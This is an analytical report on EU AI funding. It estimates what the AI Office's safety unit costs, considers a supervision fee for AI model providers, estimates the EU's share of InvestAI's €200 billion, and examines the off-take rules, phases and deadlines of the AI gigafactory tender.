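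Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models, leads lot 5. Its team includes the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project started in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

Lot 1 went to a team made up largely of specialists in AI safety and biological threats. SamuelK had worried that contracts like these would go by default to standard consultancies that knew the paperwork but not the subject. Lot 1 is worth at most about €600,000 a year, shared among six organisations. The same sum would pay for fewer than five of the Commission's own contract agents.

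### What the safety unit costs in a year

The European Commission's budget department calculates a standard yearly cost for each type of employee. For 2025 it was €237,657 for an official or temporary agent, €126,839 for a contract agent and €132,180 for a seconded national expert, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which covers the cost of enforcing the DSA. These rates include a share of building and IT costs, plus 24.2% for social contributions.

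The omnibus statement has lower rates, which work out at €188,000 for an official and about €101,000 for an external employee. The gap is close to 24.2%, so the omnibus rates probably leave out the social contributions. The higher rates are a better measure of what an employee costs the EU.

The safety unit's mix of contracts is unknown, so the low estimate counts all 40 people as contract agents at the omnibus rate, and the high estimate counts them all as officials at the full rate. The central estimate uses the mix the Commission planned for the AI Act in 2024, one official for every four contract agents, at the full rates.

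| € million per year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4.05 | 5.96 | 9.51 |
| Outside contracts | 3.03 | 3.03 | 3.11 |
| Total | 7.08 | 8.99 | 12.62 |

The estimates rest on several other assumptions:

- The unit has 40 people who all work full time throughout the year. With 36 people, the central estimate would fall by about €0.6 million.
- The safety tender costs its full value, in equal parts over three years. The high case uses the €9.33 million total.
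- All of the tender counts as a cost of the safety unit, although other units may use the results.
- The unit has no other costs. The estimate leaves out any computing power, access to models, IT systems and fees for outside experts that the tender does not cover.

The last assumption is the weakest. When enforcing the DSA in 2025, the Commission spent about as much on outside support, IT and similar items as on staff. If the safety unit did the same, its total cost would be about €12 million, near the top of the range. The central staff figure looks sounder. The Commission's DSA staff cost an average of €153,000 per FTE. At that rate, 40 people would cost €6.1 million, close to the €5.96 million in the table.

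Adding the regulation unit brings the headcount to 71 and the central estimate to about €13.6 million, including the outside contracts. Salaries and overheads for all of the Office's roughly 140 staff would come to about €21 million, assuming the same mix of permanent officials and other staff. That is probably too low, because the directorate that became the Office may have had a larger share of permanent officials.

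### Charging the companies instead

The DSA requires the Commission to charge a supervision fee to online platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. At the end of 2025, 22 platforms and two search engines were in this group.

The Commission estimates the following year's supervision costs and divides them among the companies, partly by their user numbers. No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year, as Kroet reported in March 2025. The income is reserved for supervision under the DSA.

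The fee raised €45 million for 2024 and €58 million for 2025, according to *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In 2025 the European Commission spent only €46.14 million on all its DSA enforcement work, and the fee covered €42.56 million of that. The rest came from the EU budget and paid for tasks outside the scope of the fee, such as monitoring national laws.

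The fee-funded work took up about 138 FTEs. The Commission recruited 80 people for the DSA in 2025, 54 of them for DG CNECT, the AI Office's own department. They arrived later than planned, which partly explains why the Commission spent less than it charged. Hiring was evidently slow even with secure funding. Still, DG CNECT's 54 DSA recruits in one year far exceed the roughly 15 people the AI Office seems to have added between autumn 2025 and June 2026. The comparison is imperfect because many of the DSA recruits had skills that are easier to find than expertise in testing AI models.

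The fee has also led to lawsuits from Meta, TikTok and Google over how the Commission calculated their shares. TikTok objected to the use of outside estimates of user numbers that it considered flawed, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

No one appears to have formally proposed a similar fee on providers of general-purpose AI models. The closest thing is a clause in the omnibus proposal about high-risk AI systems that need an independent check before they go on sale. The Commission would carry out that check for the systems the Office oversees, and the provider would pay for the testing. The fee would cover a specific service for finished AI systems rather than the underlying models, and it would not fund the safety unit's continuing work. The form for the omnibus's staffing needs has a column for posts financed from fees, which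 the Commission left without a number.

The Commission has shown little interest in charging fees under other laws as it does under the DSA. In July 2025 Virkkunen said the Commission had no current plans for a fee under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest technology companies. Germany and some members of the European Parliament had asked for one, according to Pakistan Today's *EU drops plan to levy oversight fees on big tech* (2025).

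The AI companies could easily afford a fee this size. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model provider's worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company Alphabet would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare. The safety unit's estimated yearly cost is about a thousandth of that fine.

Dividing the cost among developers would be harder. Under a profit-based cap like the one in the DSA, a growing developer that made no profit would pay nothing, even if it had one of the most capable models, and its profitable rivals would pay for its supervision. User numbers are also a poor guide to how much supervision a model needs, because a model with few users may still need extensive testing if it could help somebody build a weapon. A fee for AI models would probably need a different formula, perhaps based on turnover or on the number of models that carry the extra duties for systemic risk.

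## How much of InvestAI's €200 billion is EU money?

Roughly €1 billion to €8.5 billion of the €200 billion would come from the EU budget, judging by the EU's share in similar schemes. Private investors made conditional, non-binding pledges of €150 billion. The Commission announced the other €50 billion, which probably combines EU, national and private money. By late 2026, only about €1 billion of EU money was firm, all of it for the gigafactories.

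### The €150 billion and the €50 billion

The split comes from the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris on 11 February 2025. Von der Leyen welcomed a €150 billion pledge by the European AI Champions Initiative and announced that InvestAI could "top up by EUR 50 billion".

In its press release of the same day, the European Commission gave the €200 billion total and the €20 billion for gigafactories, but did not mention the €50 billion or the private pledge. Someone who read only the press release could easily have thought the whole sum was public money.

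There was also confusion about whose money the €50 billion was. Von der Leyen had not said, but Foo (2025) described it as "EU funds" in a Reuters report, *EU's AI push to get 50 billion euro boost*. Zuzanna Warso, director of research at Open Future, however, writes in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026) that the Commission assembled the sum from existing programmes, most likely with contributions from national governments.

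Some of the €50 billion is probably private money too. The European Commission planned for the EU budget to reduce the risk for other investors in the gigafactory fund, and it has said the fund's €20 billion "will be mobilised". If the rest of the €50 billion works the same way, the whole sum is an estimate of combined public and private investment.

### Who pledged the €150 billion?

General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the AI Champions Initiative. More than 60 European companies had joined by the launch, according to General Catalyst's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential* (2025). They included Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen. Some news reports gave the impression that these companies had pledged the money.

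Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* attributes the pledge to a different group of more than 20 international investors, including Blackstone, KKR, EQT, Balderton and Warburg Pincus. This may explain why the pledge stayed at €150 billion while the initiative grew to more than 110 organisations by May 2026.

The investors said they "stand ready" to spend the money over five years, an average of €30 billion a year until early 2030. The sum includes "previously raised funds", so part of it was available before the summit. The offer also depends on Europe creating a suitable "AI framework with viable investment opportunities", which means investors who find nothing worth investing in can spend nothing without breaking the pledge.

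No contract appears to bind any of the investors. Warso and Keseru (2026), in *From Frameworks to Factories*, found that neither the Commission nor the participating companies had published details of how the money would be distributed. There is also no public list of what each investor promised, according to *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), a guest article by Open Future for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Without such a list, outsiders cannot tell whether an investor has put in less than it promised.

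When a journalist asked about progress in 2025 for Communications of the ACM's *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap*, the Commission and the Champions both declined interviews. A spokeswoman for the Champions wrote only that the investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion".

The conditions also matter for the AI Office because, according to Warso and Keseru, participating firms asked the EU to postpone the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models by two years. Three quarters of the €200 billion came from an initiative whose members wanted to delay the rules that the Office enforces. The obligations for general-purpose models still took effect in August 2025.

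Warso quotes the researcher Leevi Saari, who calls this an "inversion of conditionality". Governments usually attach conditions to public money, but here private financiers attach conditions to their cooperation. A more charitable view is that investors always care about regulation and the Champions were just lobbying openly. Since the pledge has no payment schedule, it is very hard to test whether a delay would have brought in extra money.

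Much of the money may have been coming anyway. Venture capital investment in European AI companies rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025, according to Warso. Five years at the 2025 level would total $87.5 billion, roughly half the pledged sum. The comparison is loose because other investors supply some of that venture capital, and firms such as Blackstone and KKR also invest in assets that venture capital figures exclude, such as data centres.

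Warso cites a broader measure, an OECD estimate that total AI investment in the EU was about €257 billion in 2023. The investors' pledge of €30 billion a year is about 12% of that, so even if they fulfilled it in full, the effect could be hard to see in the statistics.

### Where would the public money come from?

The Commission announced a new fund but no new EU money for it. The table lists the funding sources the Commission named at the launch and explains how each one works, based on Warso and Keseru's account.

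| Source | New or redirected? | Form | EU money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Europe | Redirected | Grants and purchases | Yes |
| Horizon Europe | Redirected | Mostly grants, some equity | Yes |
| InvestEU | Redirected | Guarantees | Only the money set aside and any further losses |
| Cohesion funds | Redirected, if governments choose | Mostly grants, with some loans, guarantees and equity | Yes |
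| European Investment Bank (EIB) | Unclear, with no amount set | Loans, equity and guarantees | No, except where it manages EU money |
| National budgets | Unclear | Varies | No |

Warso attributes the reliance on old programmes to the EU's seven-year budget. The Commission cannot add to that budget on its own, so it changes the priorities of programmes that legislators have already approved. This redirects money without increasing total EU spending, so any money Horizon Europe gives to a gigafactory is no longer available for other research.

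Cohesion funds, which support the EU's poorer regions, are EU money, but the Commission has less control over them. National authorities award most of the grants, so the Commission can only encourage governments to redirect them. It does so on a web page about the gigafactories, where it also suggests using the Recovery and Resilience Facility, a temporary fund created to help countries recover from the pandemic. That fund was not among the sources named at the launch.

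The EIB belongs to the member states and raises most of the money it lends by issuing bonds. An ordinary EIB loan to a gigafactory would therefore cost the EU budget nothing. In late 2025 the EIB and the Commission signed a memorandum on financing the gigafactories. The bank advises the bidders under this memorandum, with only "potential EIB co-financing" to follow, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). Warso and Keseru found no concrete contributions in the memorandum.

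The EIB has a separate technology programme, TechEU, with €70 billion of financing for 2025–2027. AI is one of its priorities, but that does not justify adding the €70 billion, or any particular share of it, to InvestAI's total.

### How a small EU contribution becomes a large total

InvestEU guarantees loans and investments made by the EIB and other partners. A small example is the Defence Equity Facility, which operates within InvestEU's framework and has a budget of €175 million for 2024–2027 (Warso and Keseru; European Commission, 2025, reply to the European Parliament).

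1. The European Defence Fund, an EU programme, contributes €100 million.
2. The European Investment Fund (EIF), the part of the EIB Group that specialises in risk finance, adds €75 million of its own money. The facility now has €175 million.
3. The EIF puts this money into privately managed investment funds as a "cornerstone" investor, a large early backer whose presence reassures others.
4. Other investors add about €325 million if all goes to plan.
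5. The total is about €500 million, five times what the EU contributed.

The EU's €100 million here is a cash contribution. A guarantee can produce a higher multiple, because the EU sets aside only part of the amount it guarantees. If the EU had instead guaranteed €100 million and set aside 40%, the same share as in the invented example of the computing centre, €40 million would support €500 million of investment, or 12.5 times the amount set aside. At that rate, the Commission could announce €50 billion of investment after setting aside €4 billion, though the EU could lose up to the €10 billion it had guaranteed.

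Multiples can be much higher when public investors count several rounds of other people's money. The second phase of the European Tech Champions Initiative, which backs large technology funds, starts with €1.25 billion from the EIB Group. The initiative itself has a target of €15 billion. The EIB Group then counts investments by those funds and their partners to reach up to €80 billion, or 64 times its own contribution. Warso and Keseru call this last step an "aspirational multiplier". The EIF put the €80 billion figure in the title of its announcement, *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026).

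### What InvestAI had delivered by late 2026

InvestAI had delivered very little that outsiders could verify. In June 2026 Warso and Keseru described the €20 billion gigafactory fund as a political announcement without a final legal or financial structure. On 1 July, EDRi reported that the fund had raised no private capital, though it mistakenly gave the fund's size as €50 billion. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) still listed the fund's formal approval among the next steps to watch.

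The gigafactory tender is the most advanced part of InvestAI, but EuroHPC has not yet chosen the winners. No consortium can therefore have received any of the firm EU commitment, which Open Future puts at around €1 billion.

In April 2026 the Commission also announced €1 billion of funding for the use of AI in industry. That money comes mainly from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, under the Apply AI Strategy rather than InvestAI. The Commission could reasonably count it towards the €200 billion, since both programmes were named at the InvestAI launch, but it does not seem to have published a tally that includes it.

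The EU's accounts don show how much of the €200 billion is EU money, because the EU has no common label for AI spending. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, recommended one for all EU programmes. The Commission rejected the recommendation because of the cost and burden, and national governments backed the Commission that November, according to Warso and Keseru. Horizon Europe may therefore already have paid for projects that the Commission would count as part of InvestAI, but outsiders cannot add them up.

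### Is the target still €200 billion?

In November 2026 Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda announced a joint bid for a gigafactory spread over several Nordic and Baltic sites. They described InvestAI as an effort to raise €30 billion, €20 billion from private companies and €10 billion from the EU and national governments, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026).

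The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, gives those figures for the gigafactory tender alone. The companies seem to have used the name InvestAI for just the part they were bidding for. Their statement is not evidence that the Commission cut its target from €200 billion to €30 billion.

The Commission does not appear to have withdrawn the €200 billion target, but it is unclear how much it still uses the figure. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies included it in May 2026, in an entry added by a national contact point, and EconoTimes treated it as current in November. However, the Commission's list of milestones for the first year of the AI Continent Action Plan left it out, while including 19 AI factories, 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories and the €1 billion for industry.

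Larger figures have since drawn attention away from it. On 13 November 2026, von der Leyen said that Europe needed €500 billion for computing power, its own leading models and other AI investments. She expected the money to come from private investors and the next EU budget, according to dpa-AFX's *Von der Leyen* (2026). The €500 billion was an estimate of what Europe needs, not a new fund.

Twelve days later, Virkkunen presented a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum computing with a "target scale" of €50 billion. This proposal is separate from InvestAI's €50 billion. The fund has no fixed budget, and the Commission hopes for six private euros for every public one, according to Gupta (2026) in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*.

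### Are mobilisation targets useful?

The Commission's case starts from the cost of computing. Von der Leyen argued in Paris that computing requires "immediate substantial financial capital" from both the public and the private sector. The EU budget is too small and too rigid to supply that alone. If a limited amount of public money covers some of the risk, banks and pension funds may finance projects they would otherwise avoid. On this view, the total investment matters more than the EU's share, because start-ups need the computers whoever pays for them.

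Warso's main objection is that the Commission builds large headline numbers out of money it has already committed. Her best example is the €1 billion for industry. In 2018 the Commission already aimed to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from 2021, mainly through the same two programmes. Eight years later it presented the same amount as a milestone. Warso accepts that moving money within a programme can be meaningful, for instance when it shifts support from research to practical use, but she objects to presenting that money as additional.

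In 2018 the EU set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment. Gupta reports that the Commission's own monitoring service estimated the 2019 total at €7.9 billion to €9 billion, less than half the target.

The European Chips Act came much closer to its investment target. It was meant to mobilise about €86 billion for the semiconductor industry, and the Commission credits it with €80 billion. But the Act also aimed to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, and the Commission's own forecast was only 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022. A programme can therefore raise most of the planned money and still miss its purpose. The auditors also found that the Commission directly managed only about 5% of the money, which left it with little control over the result.

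Gupta argues that the EU does better when it buys something itself or guarantees a market for it, and cites EuroHPC's supercomputers as a success. If he is right, the gigafactories have better prospects than the rest of InvestAI, because the EU and national governments are to buy computing time from them, while no comparable public purchase supports the €150 billion pledge.

### How much could be EU money?

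If the entire €50 billion came from the EU budget, the EU's share of the €200 billion would be 25%. That is very unlikely under the current budget, because the Commission's 2018 aim of at least €1 billion a year for AI, mainly from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, adds up to only €7 billion over seven years.

The EU's share in comparable schemes gives a more realistic estimate. The table applies each share to the €50 billion.

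| Basis | EU share | EU money (€ billion) | Part of the €200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment for the gigafactories | Not applicable | About 1 | 0.5% |
| Money the Commission managed under the Chips Act | About 5% | 2.5 | 1.3% |
| Public share planned for the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | At most one seventh | Up to 7.1 | Up to 3.6% |
| Maximum EU share of a gigafactory's capital costs | 17% | 8.5 | 4.3% |
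| All of the €50 billion | 100% | 50 | 25% |

The first four rows give the range of €1 billion to €8.5 billion. The low end is what the EU has firmly committed so far, so it should rise if the gigafactories go ahead. The high end assumes the EU pays the maximum gigafactory share across the whole €50 billion. The one-seventh share is also a maximum for the EU, because some of the public money in that fund would come from national governments and the EIB.

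Much of any increase in the EU's contribution depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which national governments failed to agree on at a summit in late November 2026. A large AI programme in that budget could raise the contribution above €8.5 billion.

Several other things cannot be determined from what the Commission and the investors have published:

- The Commission has not broken the €50 billion down into EU, national, EIB and private money.
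- It is unclear whether an InvestEU guarantee would count at its full value or only at the amount the EU sets aside.
- Von der Leyen presented the €10 billion for AI factories separately in her speech, so the estimate leaves it out. If the Commission counts it towards the €50 billion, the EU's share could be higher.
- The €150 billion may contain some public money, because the EIF invests in private venture capital and private equity funds. If any of the investors behind the pledge manage such funds, part of their "private" capital came from a public institution.

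## How much EU money is behind the AI gigafactories?

The EU has up to €1 billion available for the gigafactories under its current budget. It may add up to €4 billion after 2027 if the next seven-year budget provides the money. National governments have to contribute at least as much as the EU, and the Commission expects private investors to put in at least €20 billion.

EuroHPC has not signed any contracts, so the €1 billion is still an offer to bidders. The EU will pay only for computing time at a working gigafactory, which makes a first payment before 2028 unlikely.

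### From a €20 billion fund to a €30 billion tender

When InvestAI launched in February 2025, the plan was a €20 billion fund of public and private money for four gigafactories. The July 2026 tender is for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors.

The "€20 billion" in the tender therefore covers only private money, unlike the earlier €20 billion, and the planned total has risen by half.

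| | February 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | Up to 7 |
| Meaning of "€20 billion" | The whole fund, public and private | Private investment only |
| Public money | No amount given | Up to €10 billion |
| Total | €20 billion | At least €30 billion if all the public money comes |
| Method | A fund that invests in the sites | Public bodies buy computing time |
| Average per site | €5 billion | About €4.3 billion |

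The EU raised the number of sites to seven after a preliminary round in 2025 drew strong interest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. The average per site fell slightly but is still within the Commission's estimate of at least €4–5 billion.

The change in how the public money is used matters more than the change in the total. The fund would have invested in the gigafactories, whereas under the tender the EU and national governments are their customers. The Commission does not seem to have cancelled the fund, so the fund could still invest in a winning consortium, but the public purchases do not depend on it.

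Some news reports overstated the EU's share. BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the whole €10 billion as EU funding, although at least half would be national money. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, pointed out that only about €1 billion was committed.

### How the EU will buy computing time

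The legal basis is Council Regulation 2026/150, which added gigafactories to EuroHPC's tasks in January 2026. Four of its rules determine how public money can be used:

- The EU may contribute at most 17% of a gigafactory's IT CAPEX, the capital cost of its computing infrastructure.
- The participating states must together contribute at least as much as the EU.
- Public bodies can either help to pay for the computers at the start or promise to buy computing time later (off-take).
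- A government that wants a gigafactory on its territory has to commit its share before the call opens.

EuroHPC JU originally planned to let each consortium choose between the two forms of support. The final tender allows only off-take, as Open Future points out. Under the tender specifications from EuroHPC JU, the purchase works like this:

1. EuroHPC ranks the bids and signs a framework contract with each winner. At the same time it signs a first purchase contract, which covers only the money available now.
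2. The consortium raises the capital and has up to 18 months to get the first part of the gigafactory working. It pays for the computers, the building and the running costs.
3. The site has to pass a technical audit before it opens.
4. The EU and the participating states then pay in instalments for five years, at a price agreed in advance, and receive computing time in return.
5. If more public money becomes available, EuroHPC signs further purchase contracts. The consortium then has up to 12 months to expand the site to its full size.

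If EuroHPC signed a contract on 1 July 2027, the gigafactory would have to open by 1 January 2029, and the payments would run until the end of 2033.

If all seven sites go ahead and EuroHPC spreads the payments evenly, the firm €1 billion comes to €200 million a year. Each medium site would receive €20 million a year from the EU, and each large one €40 million.

Off-take protects the EU if a consortium runs out of money halfway through construction, because the EU will not have paid for an unfinished building. The consortium carries that risk instead, and it has to wait to be paid.

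Because the payments come later, the support is worth less than 17% suggests. At an illustrative interest rate of 8%, €200 million paid in five year-end instalments of €40 million is worth about €160 million on the day the site opens. EuroHPC's earlier guidance for governments would have raised the total payments to reflect the consortium's cost of capital. The tender's funding rules set the limit at 17% and do not mention such an increase.

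#### What the money buys

EuroHPC wants software, support and tools for building AI models along with the chips it rents. In the first contract for a medium site, half of the computing time is for platforms on which developers and scientists can train and run their own models. The other half is for ready-to-use AI services, aimed mainly at public administrations and smaller companies. For a large site, the split is 60% to 40%.

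Nobody yet knows how much computing the public money will buy, because the bidders set the prices. The EU and the host country would together spend at least €80 million a year at a large site in the first phase. At a hypothetical price of €2 per chip per hour, €80 million would buy 40 million chip-hours, or about 4,600 chips running day and night. That is around 11% of the 40,000 chips the site must have at minimum in that phase. A higher price for the extra services would reduce this share.

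Public users who need a large block of chips at once to train a very large model would not be guaranteed one, either, because the consortium only has to provide it on a "best-efforts basis". This could be a serious limitation for a programme that the Commission first presented as a way to train the most complex models.

### The firm €1 billion and the conditional €4 billion

The tender has two lots: Lot 1 for four medium sites and Lot 2 for three large ones. Each lot has a first phase, paid for from the current EU budget, and a second phase that depends on the next budget. The table shows the maximum EU contribution in millions of euros.

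| | Lot 1, per site | Lot 1, four sites | Lot 2, per site | Lot 2, three sites | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 100 | 400 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Second phase | 400 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Both phases | 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

The firm €1 billion is 5% of the €20 billion that the Commission expects from private investors and 3.3% of the €30 billion total. If the EU pays the full €5 billion, its share of the €30 billion will be almost 17%.

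EuroHPC describes the first-phase contributions as firm, and the money is available in the current budget, but the EU becomes legally bound to a particular consortium only when EuroHPC signs the contract. The EU will spend less than €1 billion if only five bids are good enough, or if a site's computers cost less than planned.

The first phase is also much smaller than the size that defines a gigafactory, which a site reaches only in the second phase. To start receiving payments, a medium site needs only 25,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the largest existing AI factory has, and a large site needs 40,000.

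| Minimum H100-equivalents | First phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Four medium sites | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Three large sites | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| All seven sites | 220,000 | 600,000 |

The firm money therefore supports a little over a third of the planned minimum capacity. Consortia may build more than the minimum in either phase, but that will not raise the EU's maximum contribution.

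Bidders must submit a binding roadmap for expanding to full size, even though the amount of public money for that expansion is only an estimate. However, the 12-month deadline for expanding starts only when the additional funds are available and the second phase formally begins, so a consortium probably does not have to expand on schedule if the EU cannot pay.

### Will the EU ever pay the full €5 billion?

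The 17% limit applies separately to each phase, and the EU pays whichever is lower: the fixed maximum or 17% of IT CAPEX. To receive the €200 million for the first phase of a large site, a consortium must therefore spend at least €200 million ÷ 0.17, or about €1.18 billion, on computing infrastructure. The same calculation gives the following minimum spending, in billions of euros:

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven sites |
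|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 0.59 | 1.18 | 5.9 |
| Second phase | 2.35 | 4.71 | 23.5 |
| Both phases | 2.94 | 5.88 | 29.4 |

IT CAPEX includes chips, memory, storage, networks, racks, cooling for the computers, and the software needed to run them. It leaves out VAT, the building, site preparation, and running costs.

A medium site could plausibly reach its maximum. If it costs €4 billion and a fifth goes on the building and other excluded items, €3.2 billion is left for IT CAPEX, more than the €2.94 billion required.

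This would be harder for a large site. If the site costs €5 billion and again spends a fifth on excluded items, its IT CAPEX is €4 billion. The EU could then pay at most €680 million rather than €1 billion. Even if the whole €5 billion went on computing infrastructure, the limit would be €850 million.

On these assumptions, four medium sites and three large ones would cost €31 billion, close to the Commission's total. But the EU would pay only about €4 billion of the €5 billion, so the conditional part would be about €3 billion. The one-fifth share is a guess, and the Commission's €4–5 billion per site is a minimum. A consortium that builds a much larger site could still receive the full amount.

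The tender contains some evidence that EuroHPC expects larger sites. The minimum number of chips for a medium site triples between the phases, but its power capacity is supposed to rise four- to eightfold, from 15–30 megawatts to at least 120. For a large site, power capacity rises from an indicative 20–50 megawatts to a required 150. Sites with that much power would have room for many more chips than the minimum, and the extra chips would raise their IT CAPEX.

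#### Adding €10 billion to €20 billion

More fundamentally, the €30 billion total could count some money twice, because it adds public payments to private investment. The consortium has to finance the whole site at the start, and the public payments come later as income. Some of that income may help repay loans already counted as private investment.

Suppose that private investors supply exactly €20 billion, that the consortia have no other capital, and that they spend all of it on computing infrastructure. The 17% limit would then cap the EU's contribution at €3.4 billion. If national governments contributed the same amount, public money would total €6.8 billion, well short of the advertised €10 billion.

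The Commission's figures are much more consistent if the consortia raise about €30 billion at the start and borrow €10 billion of it against the promised public payments. That may be what the Commission means, and banks often lend against long-term contracts. But private investors and banks would then have to provide €30 billion before the public pays anything, and most of the public contracts that would back the loans do not exist yet.

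### The money from national governments

Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement with EuroHPC. Agence Europe lists them by lot:

| | Participating countries | Contributing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lot 1 | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Sweden |
| Lot 2 | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain | None |

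The participating countries appear to be those that want to host a main site, while the contributing countries would support a shared one. If so, five countries are competing for four medium sites and five for three large ones.

EuroHPC would match the amounts offered by France and Portugal. France has committed to order €100 million of computing capacity from a gigafactory on its territory, mainly for public administrations, research and hospitals. That amount is exactly what a medium site needs in the first phase. Portugal wants a large site at Sines, on its Atlantic coast, and offers up to €200 million, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

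Several countries can share the national part. For a large site, one could contribute €120 million and another €80 million. If a gigafactory has sites in several countries, the EU normally divides its money in proportion to the number of chips at each. If the EU contributes €200 million, a main site with 40,000 chips would get €160 million and a linked site with 10,000 would get €40 million. When more than one site reaches full gigafactory size, those sites share the EU money equally.

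Adding up all the national commitments would overstate what governments will spend. If each of the five countries in Lot 2 promised €200 million, the promises would total €1 billion. But if there were three winners, each in a different country, only those three countries would pay, for a total of €600 million.

Governments can contribute more than the EU to secure extra computing time, but the excess must comply with the EU's state aid rules, which limit subsidies to companies. If it doesn't, they reduce their combined contribution to match the EU's. The most likely public total for the first phase is therefore about €2 billion, half from the EU and half from governments.

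That equal split may understate the EU's share. EuroHPC told governments in its guidance that they could plan their commitments around the EU's pandemic recovery fund, and it also mentioned cohesion funds. A country that used either would be matching EU money with other EU money, but that money would count as national in the tender's figures. It is unclear whether any of the 18 governments have done this, so the €1 billion, which is the EU's direct contribution through EuroHPC, may not be all the EU money involved.

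### The 2028–2034 budget

Four fifths of the EU's possible contribution depends on its next long-term budget (the MFF). National governments failed to agree on that budget at their summit in late November 2026, 13 months before the current one ends. To adopt it, they must agree unanimously and get the European Parliament's consent.

A failed summit at this stage is not unusual. Governments adopted the current MFF in December 2020, two weeks before it began. If they miss the deadline this time, the EU treaties extend the spending limits from the current MFF's final year. The extension would keep the EU running but would not by itself create the new programmes that are supposed to pay for the gigafactories.

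An agreement on the overall budget would not settle the matter either. The tender makes the second-phase money conditional on several further steps:

- The EU has to adopt the spending programmes that would provide the money.
- It has to set up a successor to EuroHPC.
- The responsible bodies have to adopt a financing decision and a work programme.
- The annual EU budgets have to contain the necessary amounts.
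- The consortium has to meet the objectives in its contract.

The tender describes all amounts from 2028 onwards as "indicative". It contains no guaranteed minimum for the second phase, so the EU could cut the €4 billion, even to zero, without breaking a contract. The national contributions to the second phase are also estimates, and governments can increase them over time.

It is unclear how much the governments have discussed AI computing in their negotiations. Von der Leyen's estimate that Europe needs €500 billion for AI relies partly on the next budget, but she did not promise an amount for the gigafactories.

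A late budget could also shorten the period in which the EU can buy computing time. The framework contracts last six and a half years, so one signed on 1 July 2027 would end at the start of 2034. If second-phase money becomes available in January 2029 and the consortium takes a year to expand, the EU would have only four years to use the extra computing time. It would then have to pay more per year or buy less, unless it extended the arrangement.

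The contracts for the firm €1 billion need to be signed by 31 December 2027, the last day of the current MFF. EuroHPC plans to choose the winners in early 2027, which leaves most of the year for signing. Another few months of delay would be manageable, but a failed tender followed by a new one could put even this money at risk.

### Moving deadlines

EuroHPC originally set 12 November 2026 as the deadline for both lots. It has since changed several times.

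| Date of the news | Lot 1 deadline | Lot 2 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| 22 October 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| 5 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |
| 30 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

EuroHPC JU delayed Lot 1 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. Without a national commitment, a bidder cannot show that it meets the matching rule.

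EuroHPC's earlier guidance let a government commit money provisionally if its annual budget was not ready, as long as it confirmed the money six weeks before bids were due. If that rule still applies, the original deadline required confirmation by 1 October, before many parliaments had voted on the next year's budget. The new deadline would move the confirmation date to 24 December, which is probably why EuroHPC chose February instead of adding a few weeks.

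EuroHPC most recently extended the Lot 2 deadline from 3 December to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare their proposals, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), a Europa Press report. There is therefore no final count of bids from 3 December. The Commission still planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction that year.

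#### Were there really no bids?

On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had extended the deadline after receiving no offers. Readers could easily take the lack of offers to mean that nobody wanted to build a gigafactory.

The report may be correct, but it is weak evidence of a lack of interest because the original deadline was still three weeks away. Bidders for a contract this large have little reason to submit early, since they can use the remaining time to improve their prices and negotiate with customers. Zero submissions on 12 November would have been much more worrying.

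In a notice of 5 November, EuroHPC told bidders that it would disregard all draft and submitted tenders in the system for technical reasons and that they would have to submit them again through new links. The notice does not show how many finished bids the system contained, if any, because the instruction would make sense even if there were none.

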